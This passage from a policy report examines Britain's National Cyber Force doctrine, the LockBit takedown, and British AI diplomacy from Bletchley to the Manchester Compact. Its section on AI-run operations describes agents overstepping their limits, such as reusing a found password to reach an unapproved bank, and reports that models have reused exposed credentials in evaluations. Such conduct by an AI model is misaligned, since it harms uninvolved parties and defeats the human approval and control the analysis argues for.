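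Technical takedowns tend to have only a short-term impact, so the NCA also attacked LockBit's reputation. It revealed the usernames of all 194 affiliates and showed that the group had failed to delete victims' data after they paid. It also used LockBit's own website to count down to naming the group's leader, who had been so sure of his anonymity that he had offered $10 million to anyone who could identify him. In May 2024 Britain, the United States and Australia named him as Dmitry Khoroshev and imposed sanctions. The disclosures gave affiliates reason to doubt that LockBit could protect them and victims reason to doubt that paying would help.

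LockBit opened a new website within a week but filled it with victims from earlier attacks. According to Kello and Harknett, it never recovered effectively, and ransomware groups have since become smaller and more cautious. Those wider changes may have other causes. Some of the evidence also comes from interviews with NCA officials, who had reason to view their own operation favourably.

The case supports the idea that distrust can outlast technical damage. It is weaker evidence for the NCF's method, because the NCA announced its success, mocked its target and worked with partners who could make arrests. The NCF would lose the benefits of ambiguity if it publicised its operations in the same way. Kello and Harknett concluded that the two agencies had independently recognised the value of cognitive effects. But one of the NCA officials they interviewed was Babbage, the NCF's first commander,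 so the agencies were not entirely separate.

The National Cyber Force admitted that it is often very hard to measure the effect of covert operations. It can tell fairly easily whether a device has stopped working properly, but it is harder to tell whether the fault affected what the adversary achieved, or whether something else was responsible. Measurement is harder still because the doctrine aims to change what people think, and those people may not know that an operation took place. Analysts could follow LockBit's decline through public information, but a foreign intelligence service that no longer trusts its own database is unlikely to disclose that.

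The NCF said it was developing better measures, partly so that it could demonstrate "an increasing return" on the government's investment. This is an awkward aim for an assessment because it assumes a favourable result. Joe Devanny, in the RUSI evaluation, suggested that the force follow the NCA's example and publicise some specific successes. Outsiders could then examine those cases, although the NCF would choose them and presumably leave out its failures.

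### Whether restraint weakens Britain

Although the NCF funded the 2026 volume, contributors criticised the force's principles. They disagree about whether these principles put Britain at a disadvantage against adversaries who accept fewer limits.

Van der Walt, Hamila, Derbyshire and Ridley, of the security company Orange Cyberdefense, argue that the principles can make operations more effective. They accept that planning and approval take time. They also suspect that the process leads operators to favour disabling computers, because a technical effect is easier to justify and measure than a change in someone's beliefs. But they blame this on Britain's narrow, technical idea of cyberspace. They propose that the government agree its political aims, escalation limits and standards of evidence in advance. Operators could then act quickly within those limits without asking permission for each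 step, much as soldiers do under rules of engagement.

Having ministers approve limits in advance could reduce delays, but the four authors rely on published doctrine and a few publicised operations, so they cannot show how serious the delays are. Ministers would also know less about each operation they were authorising. The authors add that Russian and Chinese hackers also face constraints, such as political control from above. Such control does little to protect the people they attack, since hackers who obey the Kremlin can still target a foreign hospital.

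Soesanto and Gajos, two researchers with backgrounds at ETH Zurich's Center for Security Studies, are much more worried about wartime. They warn that "self-limitation invites exploitation" and that Britain cannot rely on excessive caution if it wants decisive results. They describe six kinds of campaign, with different targets:

- weapons and military command systems
- infrastructure that supports military operations, such as railways, ports and power supplies
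- arms factories and repair facilities
- the civilian economy
- courts, tax offices and other civil administration
- systems that people need to survive, such as water, hospitals and food supplies

They then assess each campaign against the law of armed conflict. They find that campaigns aimed at civilians comply least, and conclude that the campaign against water and hospitals violates all of that law's principles.

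This assessment weakens their case against the NCF's paper. The law of armed conflict would prohibit Britain from cutting off a city's water to force a surrender, whatever principles the NCF published. Military systems, by contrast, are mostly lawful targets. In the model they present, campaigns against military systems and the infrastructure behind them peak in the opening assault, while attacks on civilian life become more important later. The claim that restraint puts Britain at a disadvantage is most plausible for infrastructure that serves both an army and the public. An adversary that ignores harm to civilians can attack all of it, while Britain must establish a military purpose and weigh the harm.

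Soesanto and Gajos's model cannot show how much Britain loses by limiting its cyber operations, because it depends on their own judgement about priorities. They give each campaign 50 points of effort and decide how to spread them across the phases of a war. They also acknowledge that no cyber operation has yet stopped a tank, conquered territory or directly killed anyone, so it is hard to know how much Britain would gain by accepting fewer limits. In the volume's conclusion, Conrad Prince, a former senior intelligence official, argues that states with few constraints surely have more options, but that democracies need to behave responsibly to win public permission to use cyber capabilities at all.

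The most specific proposals come from DW, an NCF official writing in a personal capacity, who imagines three versions of the world in 2035 and argues that some of the principles will need to change. DW would replace "precise" with "proportionate". If a narrowly designed operation misses its target, planners have to start again, and the target may repair the weakness within hours. Operators who knew how much harm was acceptable could switch to another suitable target.

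A precise operation affects only its intended target, while a proportionate one does no harm that is excessive for the expected benefit. An operation could spread well beyond its target and still be proportionate if the target was important enough. DW maintains that British operations would not become indiscriminate, but it would be safer to add the new principle than to replace an existing one with it.

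DW also suggests that Britain reconsider where influence becomes unlawful coercion. Future operators might control almost all the information that reaches a foreign leader, and so lead them to make decisions they would never otherwise make. DW accepts that this could be an unlawful intervention under Britain's current reading of the law. Changing that reading would give the NCF more freedom but make it harder for Britain to object if another state manipulated British ministers in the same way.

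### Operations run partly by AI

The 2023 paper does not discuss AI, but it requires the NCF to design and use capabilities "in a way that is predictable and controllable", with risks proportionate to the intended result. Developers of ordinary malware can decide in advance what it will do and test it on a copy of the target's system. An AI agent, a model that chooses its own steps and carries them out with software tools, is harder to test because it may take a different route each time to the goal its operators set.

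AI that translates stolen documents or drafts code raises fewer problems, because a person can check its work before anything reaches the target. The difficulty grows when an agent acts inside someone else's network. An agent ordered to disrupt a sanctions-evasion scheme might find a password that also opens an ordinary bank's systems. Using it might be the quickest way to succeed, but ministers would not have approved an operation against the bank, and nobody would have assessed the effect on its customers. Martin reported that models have already reused exposed credentials in this way during security evaluations.

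To meet its own standard, the NCF would need technical barriers that limit which systems an AI agent can reach, since the agent might not follow instructions. It would have to test the agent repeatedly, because one safe run would not guarantee that the next would be safe. Operators would need a reliable way to stop the agent, and the Investigatory Powers Commissioner would need records of what it did and who approved each stage.

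Secrecy makes the agent harder to test and control. Operators may know too little about a foreign network to build an accurate copy for testing. Messages to and from the agent could reveal the operation, but if operators cut contact to avoid detection, they could no longer stop the agent.

The doctrine of cognitive effect poses a further problem, because an AI agent trying to make officials distrust their own database would not get the clear feedback that Chismon sees as an attacker's advantage. It might do too little to matter, or so much that the officials realised they were under attack. Andrew Dwyer, a co-author of the 2026 volume's conclusion, warns that Britain's reputation as a responsible power could suffer if it automates such operations without careful management.

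The NCF nevertheless has good reasons to want AI agents. It has acknowledged a shortage of many of the skills it needs, and the NCSC now says AI's offensive capability has undergone a "major step change". DW wants operators to develop autonomous tools that can switch rapidly from planned targets to others that appear only briefly. Ministers would then have to approve types of target in advance, and software would determine which systems qualified. This would be hard to reconcile with the precision the NCF promised in 2023.

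Little is public about how British forces use AI in cyber operations. DW discusses how future operators might use it but describes no British operation that has done so. The Ministry of Defence set out its general approach to AI in a 2022 policy, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*. According to the policy, as quoted in DW, "rigorous human control" over AI-enabled systems does not always require "some form of real-time human supervision". This seems to allow an agent to work unsupervised for a time, but DW notes that the context is defensive and concludes that the government does not yet seem ready to relax its constraints on offensive use.

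Prince has called on the NCF to explain how its thinking has developed since 2023. For operations that use AI, the NCF would most need to explain whether an agent may ever choose a target that no person has approved.

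## The Bletchley Declaration and the limits Britain has sought since

The NCF's 2023 paper set standards for Britain's cyber operators. Seven months later, on 1 and 2 November 2023, the government hosted other countries at Bletchley Park to discuss the risks of advanced AI. The declaration they agreed is about the companies that build AI and the governments that supervise them. It does not cover governments' use of AI to attack each other, and Britain's later AI agreements mostly don't either.

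### What the countries agreed at Bletchley

According to the UK government's *Countries agree to safe and responsible development of frontier AI* (2023), 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union endorsed the Bletchley Declaration. New Zealand joined in October 2024. General Magowan has reportedly confirmed British cyber operations against China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, of which only China endorsed the declaration.

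The declaration concerns "frontier" AI, meaning highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones available, along with some narrower systems that could cause harm. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, the governments warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". The text mentions cybersecurity only once, where the governments say they are "especially concerned" about risks in that field and others such as biotechnology.

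The governments resolved to identify the risks they share and build a common scientific understanding of them. Each would also develop its own policies, which might differ with national circumstances and law. They promised to support an international research network and meet again in 2024. They used their strongest language for developers of unusually powerful models, who they said have a "particularly strong responsibility" to test them and keep them safe.

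The declaration does not mention military uses of AI or cyber attacks by states. It contains no prohibitions or means of enforcement, and the governments qualified their intentions with "as appropriate" or "where appropriate" five times. They expressed concern about "intentional misuse" but did not define it. A government that used a frontier model to break into another country's power grid could therefore claim that this was a legitimate use.

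The best argument for the declaration is the range of countries that accepted it, and a text that banned anything would probably have attracted fewer. Ministers described it fairly modestly in the UK Parliament's *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023) as "an initial, mutual understanding" of frontier AI and its risks. If American and Chinese officials both accept that AI could make cyber attacks much more harmful, they have a starting point for discussing limits. Outside the declaration, countries and companies at the summit agreed that frontier models should undergo safety tests before and after release, and Britain commissioned the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to lead an international report on the science.

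The Bletchley Declaration forbids nothing, so no government can break it. The Chinese state-sponsored group that used Claude for espionage in 2025 did not violate it. The NCSC judges it highly likely that China intends to use AI against British infrastructure, and doing so would not violate the declaration either. Nor would a British operation that used AI against China. In 2023 it was reasonable to defend the declaration as a first step, but that defence now depends on what governments have agreed since.

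### Hacking tools for sale and the 2025 Paris summit

Britain's next initiative, the Pall Mall Process, dealt directly with hacking. Britain and France launched it in February 2024 as a series of talks about companies that sell spyware, software exploits and hacking services. In a declaration that month, the participants accepted that such tools have legitimate uses but objected to irresponsible ones. In April 2025 a smaller group of governments endorsed a voluntary code of practice under which states would regulate the trade and supervise their own agencies' use of the tools.

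The code's four principles are accountability, precision, oversight and transparency. The first two are also principles of the NCF, so Britain is asking other governments to accept standards much like those it has published for itself. Police forces and intelligence agencies may still buy and use tools to break into phones or networks if they have legal authority and proper oversight.

Regulating the market is useful because many governments cannot build these tools themselves. It works less well if important sellers operate in countries that don't take part, and Israel, home to the spyware maker NSO Group, did not endorse the 2024 declaration. AI may also weaken the approach. In autumn 2026, attackers combined cheap open models with ordinary security-testing software, and a government that can do the same needs specialist suppliers less.

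In February 2025, two months before the code appeared, Britain and the United States refused to sign a broader statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, which about sixty countries, including China, backed at the Paris AI Action Summit. The British government said it agreed with much of the text but wanted more practical clarity on global governance and a more serious treatment of national security. The same objections apply to the Bletchley Declaration, which is vague about governance and does not mention national security. But the refusal matched a change of emphasis at home, where within days the government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and directed it towards threats such as cyber attacks.

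### The Paris Call of November 2026

Britain did sign the next Paris text, although it was missing from the first lists. On 9 November 2026 President Macron hosted a meeting of political leaders and AI executives, many of whom joined by video, and published the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) listed six governments: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands. The British Prime Minister's Office summary of Andy Burnham's part in the meeting, *PM call with President Macron of France* (2026), did not mention signing.

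A day later the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed nine governments, adding Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, and gave 9 November as the date for all of them. According to the Canadian page, its list was still being updated, so the Dutch one is probably more complete.

The signatories promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models, focused particularly on dangerous misuse, including in cyber attacks. They will publish the non-sensitive results in a standard format. They also want governments and companies to promptly share information about serious cyber incidents and cases where people lose control of an AI system. Developers promised to disclose known risks and build in ways to shut their models down.

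This goes further than Bletchley and could help defenders. If an AI company notices that someone is using its model to probe electricity companies, a fast warning could reach the NCSC before the attackers get in. But the governments made no promises about their own cyber operations. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA complained that the text is too weak. The text also sets no shared limits on risk and has far fewer supporters than the Bletchley Declaration. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions.

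### The Manchester Compact

Burnham wants a wider agreement in 2027, when Britain chairs the G20. In September 2026 he told the UN General Assembly that Britain would work towards common global principles and standards for AI, according to B.T.'s *Storbritannien vil lede an i udviklingen af AI-standarder* (2026). Stanciuc's *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (2026) reports that he presented Britain as an honest broker.

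On 30 November he gave the plan a name, the "Manchester Compact", and called for a "line in the sand". The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in
- developers are open with governments and the public about risks, and report incidents quickly
- independent experts can check how developers manage those risks
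- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine and stays out of the hands of "bad actors"

Burnham says humans must always keep control of AI. The immediate reason was a letter in which the AI Security Institute warned that AI companies are using AI to build their next models and that capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them. But a hostile state with full control of its AI could still use it to black out a city without breaching the first guardrail. The fourth guardrail comes closer to covering such an attack, but Burnham did not explain who counts as a bad actor, and few governments would describe themselves as one.

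The announcement followed an attack on the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays benefits and state pensions. Burnham told MPs that the NCSC had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined, according to the transcript in Byrne's *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026). This is the clearest figure yet for the NCSC's "marked rise". However, he did not give the totals, and some of the increase may come from victims reporting more.

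He responded to these attacks with domestic measures. The government will pass a bill that toughens security rules for essential services such as health, energy and water, and requires them to report serious attacks within 24 hours. It has put another £500 million into AI testing, AI-powered cyber defences and protection for schools, hospitals and councils, and will publish a National Cyber Action Plan on 9 December. So Britain seeks an international agreement on keeping AI under control, but treats AI-enabled attacks mainly as a matter for its own defences.

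Even the narrower agreement will be difficult. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government has put the agreement ahead of a dedicated British AI law, despite pressure from Parliament for stronger oversight at home. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), which draws on reporting by Politico, describes American reservations, Chinese ambitions, lobbying by technology companies and a very tight timetable. Russia is also a G20 member, so if Britain wanted the compact to limit state cyber attacks, it would have to negotiate with a government it accuses of carrying them out.

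### The attack on Poland's grid

Britain made one of those accusations on 13 July 2026, when it and the European Union blamed Centre 16 of the FSB, Russia's security service, for an attack on Poland's power grid in December 2025. According to SC Media's *UK and EU attribute Poland power grid attack to Russia’s FSB* (2026), the attackers tried to cut communications between renewable energy equipment and power distributors, and to deploy destructive malware called DynoWiper. They did not cause widespread disruption, but the British government said they could have left 500,000 people without electricity in midwinter, B.T. reported in *EU og Storbritannien giver Rusland ansvar for cyberangreb i Europa* (2026).

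On the same day, Britain imposed sanctions on 24 people and organisations for cyber and other covert operations, according to The Straits Times' *UK targets Russian cyber networks with new sanctions* (2026). Those sanctioned included three senior figures in the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, and criminals who worked with Russian intelligence. *EU and UK sanction Russia's entire cyber ecosystem* (Stan, 2026) described the measures as the first joint package of its kind. Foreign Secretary Yvette Cooper said they showed that Russia could not hide behind proxy groups.

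In practice, this is how Britain enforces limits on state cyber attacks. Officials worked out who was responsible, persuaded allies to agree, named the culprit and penalised it, all without a court or inspector. The NCSC and its partners also used the announcement to tell organisations which outdated network settings the attackers look for.

Britain can use this method without proving a breach of international law, since a state may impose sanctions for conduct that is merely unfriendly. In the passages B.T. quotes, the government called the attack reckless and irresponsible, which are political terms. But the accusation came more than six months after the attack, and it is hard to know whether sanctions deter intelligence officers who may never travel to Britain or keep money there.

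### No red line for infrastructure

Attacks like this one would be easier to condemn if governments had already agreed to ban them. The Bletchley Declaration, the Paris Call and Burnham's four guardrails contain no such ban. Braverman's list of potentially unlawful operations comes closer, but it covers only coercive ones and does not single out AI. At the UN, where states agreed in July 2025 to set up a permanent forum on cyber security, Britain has long argued that existing law applies.

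A red line specifically for AI-enabled attacks would require proof that the attackers used AI, which could be hard to obtain. Burnham said the speed and nature of the DWP attack suggested that the attackers had used AI tools, but investigators were still examining the attack. A government accused of crossing the line could admit to an attack but deny using AI. The case against Russia over Poland's grid did not need evidence of AI use, because it rested on who the attackers were and what they tried to do. A rule against cutting off civilians' electricity, whatever tools the attackers used, would be easier to apply.

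### Three attacks compared

Existing law, the NCF's principles and the Bletchley Declaration have quite different consequences for three attacks that an AI agent might carry out.

| Attack | Law, as Britain reads it | NCF principles | Bletchley Declaration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting civilian power in peacetime | Forbidden if it is coercive or amounts to force; less clear for a brief outage | Forbidden where the law forbids it; otherwise very hard to justify | Concern about misuse, but no ban |
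| Disrupting a military command network in war | Allowed within the law of armed conflict | Allowed if precise and calibrated | Not covered |
| Wiping a ransomware gang's servers | Usually allowed, even without the host country's consent | Allowed if operators limit harm to others | Not covered |

Suppose a state's AI agent cuts electricity to half a million people in January. If patients die because hospitals lose power, the attack could count as a use of force. Even if nobody dies, it could be an unlawful intervention on Braverman's wider test, and it would go against the UN norm on critical infrastructure. The law is less clear about a ten-minute outage, which might be neither a use of force nor coercive. A state might try to justify a limited power cut as a countermeasure against an earlier unlawful act, though it would struggle to show that harm to so many civilians was proportionate.

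The state would still be responsible even though the agent chose the steps. But the norm uses the word "intentionally", so if the state had sent the agent only to copy data and the agent shut down a substation by mistake, the state could deny that it had intentionally damaged anything. The NCF's requirement that its capabilities be predictable and controllable is stricter because it applies before the operation begins. It would count against sending an agent that might make such a mistake, whatever the agent's orders were.

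An enemy's military command network is a lawful target in war, and attacking it with software may kill fewer people than bombing it. But armies share networks with civilians. When Russia attacked the Viasat satellite network in February 2022, as it invaded Ukraine, it also cut off remote monitoring of thousands of wind turbines in Germany. Commanders would have to anticipate such effects and decide whether they were excessive relative to the military benefit.

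Under the NCF's principles, planners would also have to consider escalation. If the same network carried orders to nuclear forces, an enemy who lost contact with those forces might fear that a nuclear strike was coming. An operation could therefore be lawful and well aimed but still not be calibrated. If an AI agent moved through the network faster than its operators could follow, this risk would be harder to manage.

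An operation against a ransomware gang abroad has much the same legal position as deleting a terrorist group's propaganda from a foreign server. Britain does not see it as an automatic breach of international law, but Norway might regard it as a violation of the host country's sovereignty.

The harder question for the NCF would be what else is on the servers. A gang may rent space on machines that also host ordinary businesses, and an agent told to wipe everything could destroy those businesses' data. The gang's own files may also be valuable. When police took over LockBit's systems in 2024, they gained access to its decryption tools. An agent that had wiped the servers might have destroyed tools that victims needed to recover their files.
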